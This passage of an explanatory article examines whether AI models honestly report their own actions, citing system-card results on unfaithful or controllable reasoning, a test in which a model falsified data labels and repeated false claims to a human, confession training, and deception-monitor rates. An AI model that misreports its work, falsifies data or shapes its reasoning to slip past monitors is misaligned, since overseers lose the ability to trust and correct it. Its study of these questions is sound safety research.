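Reasoning is also an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) indicates, and it may become less useful. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When asked to write it in a particular way, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Finding nothing incriminating in a model's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of an honest mistake than it was a year earlier.

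Experiments can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. One is to change the log and ask the agent again. If it reports "the tests passed" whether they passed, failed or never ran, it is probably guessing or repeating a stock phrase. Another is to change what the agent gains from a false answer. If it lists its commands correctly when asked neutrally but claims an extra test run when the user demands proof of success, it had the information but didn't report it honestly.

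The GPT-6 Astra card reports an Apollo Research test similar to the second experiment. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra produced no false labels. At the original rate, about 34 of those runs would have had them. A warning about harm shouldn't eliminate ordinary labelling errors, although it may have made the model more careful. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld corrections. That makes a simple mistake less likely, but without the transcripts we can't tell whether Astra could still see the evidence against those claims.

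One could also ask the model separately whether its reply was honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report its own shortcuts and broken instructions. Across five hallucination tests in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, and confessed to a hallucination that hadn't happened in 11%. It therefore admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but about 22% of its confessions were false. A confession can itself be a guess, and a model can't confess to an error it doesn't know about.

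### How often does it happen in real use?

The tests above use situations chosen to cause false reports, so their rates are probably much higher than those in ordinary use. OpenAI also ran a monitor on the reasoning behind large samples of ordinary ChatGPT replies. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In a later comparison, the rates were 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. These figures include invented facts, overconfidence and other faults, so the rate of deception about the model's own past actions is lower, but by an unknown amount.

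On a set of labelled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If the same held for real traffic, GPT-5's true rate would be $2.1\%\times0.81/0.84\approx2.0\%$. But false alarms usually make up a larger share of flags when deception is rare, so the true rate could be well below that.

More recent cards estimate rates by having the new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that this can't fully recreate real use and that the traffic changes over time. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented whether work was complete about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. However, when OpenAI compared simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5, they typically differed by a factor of 1.5. Some of that error should cancel out because both models go through the same simulation, but the 30% difference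 is still a rough estimate.

These measurements cover one company's models, and OpenAI chooses which tests to run, which conversations to describe and how much detail to give. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) cites two Stanford researchers who say the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Published numbers can also be wrong. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* describes a chart that gave GPT-5 a coding deception rate of 50%, against 47.4% for o3, although o3's bar was about three times as tall. The bar heights fit the 17% for GPT-5 in the system card, so the printed 50% was probably the mistake. Readers could catch it because OpenAI had published the result twice, which it rarely does for the individual transcripts behind its rates.
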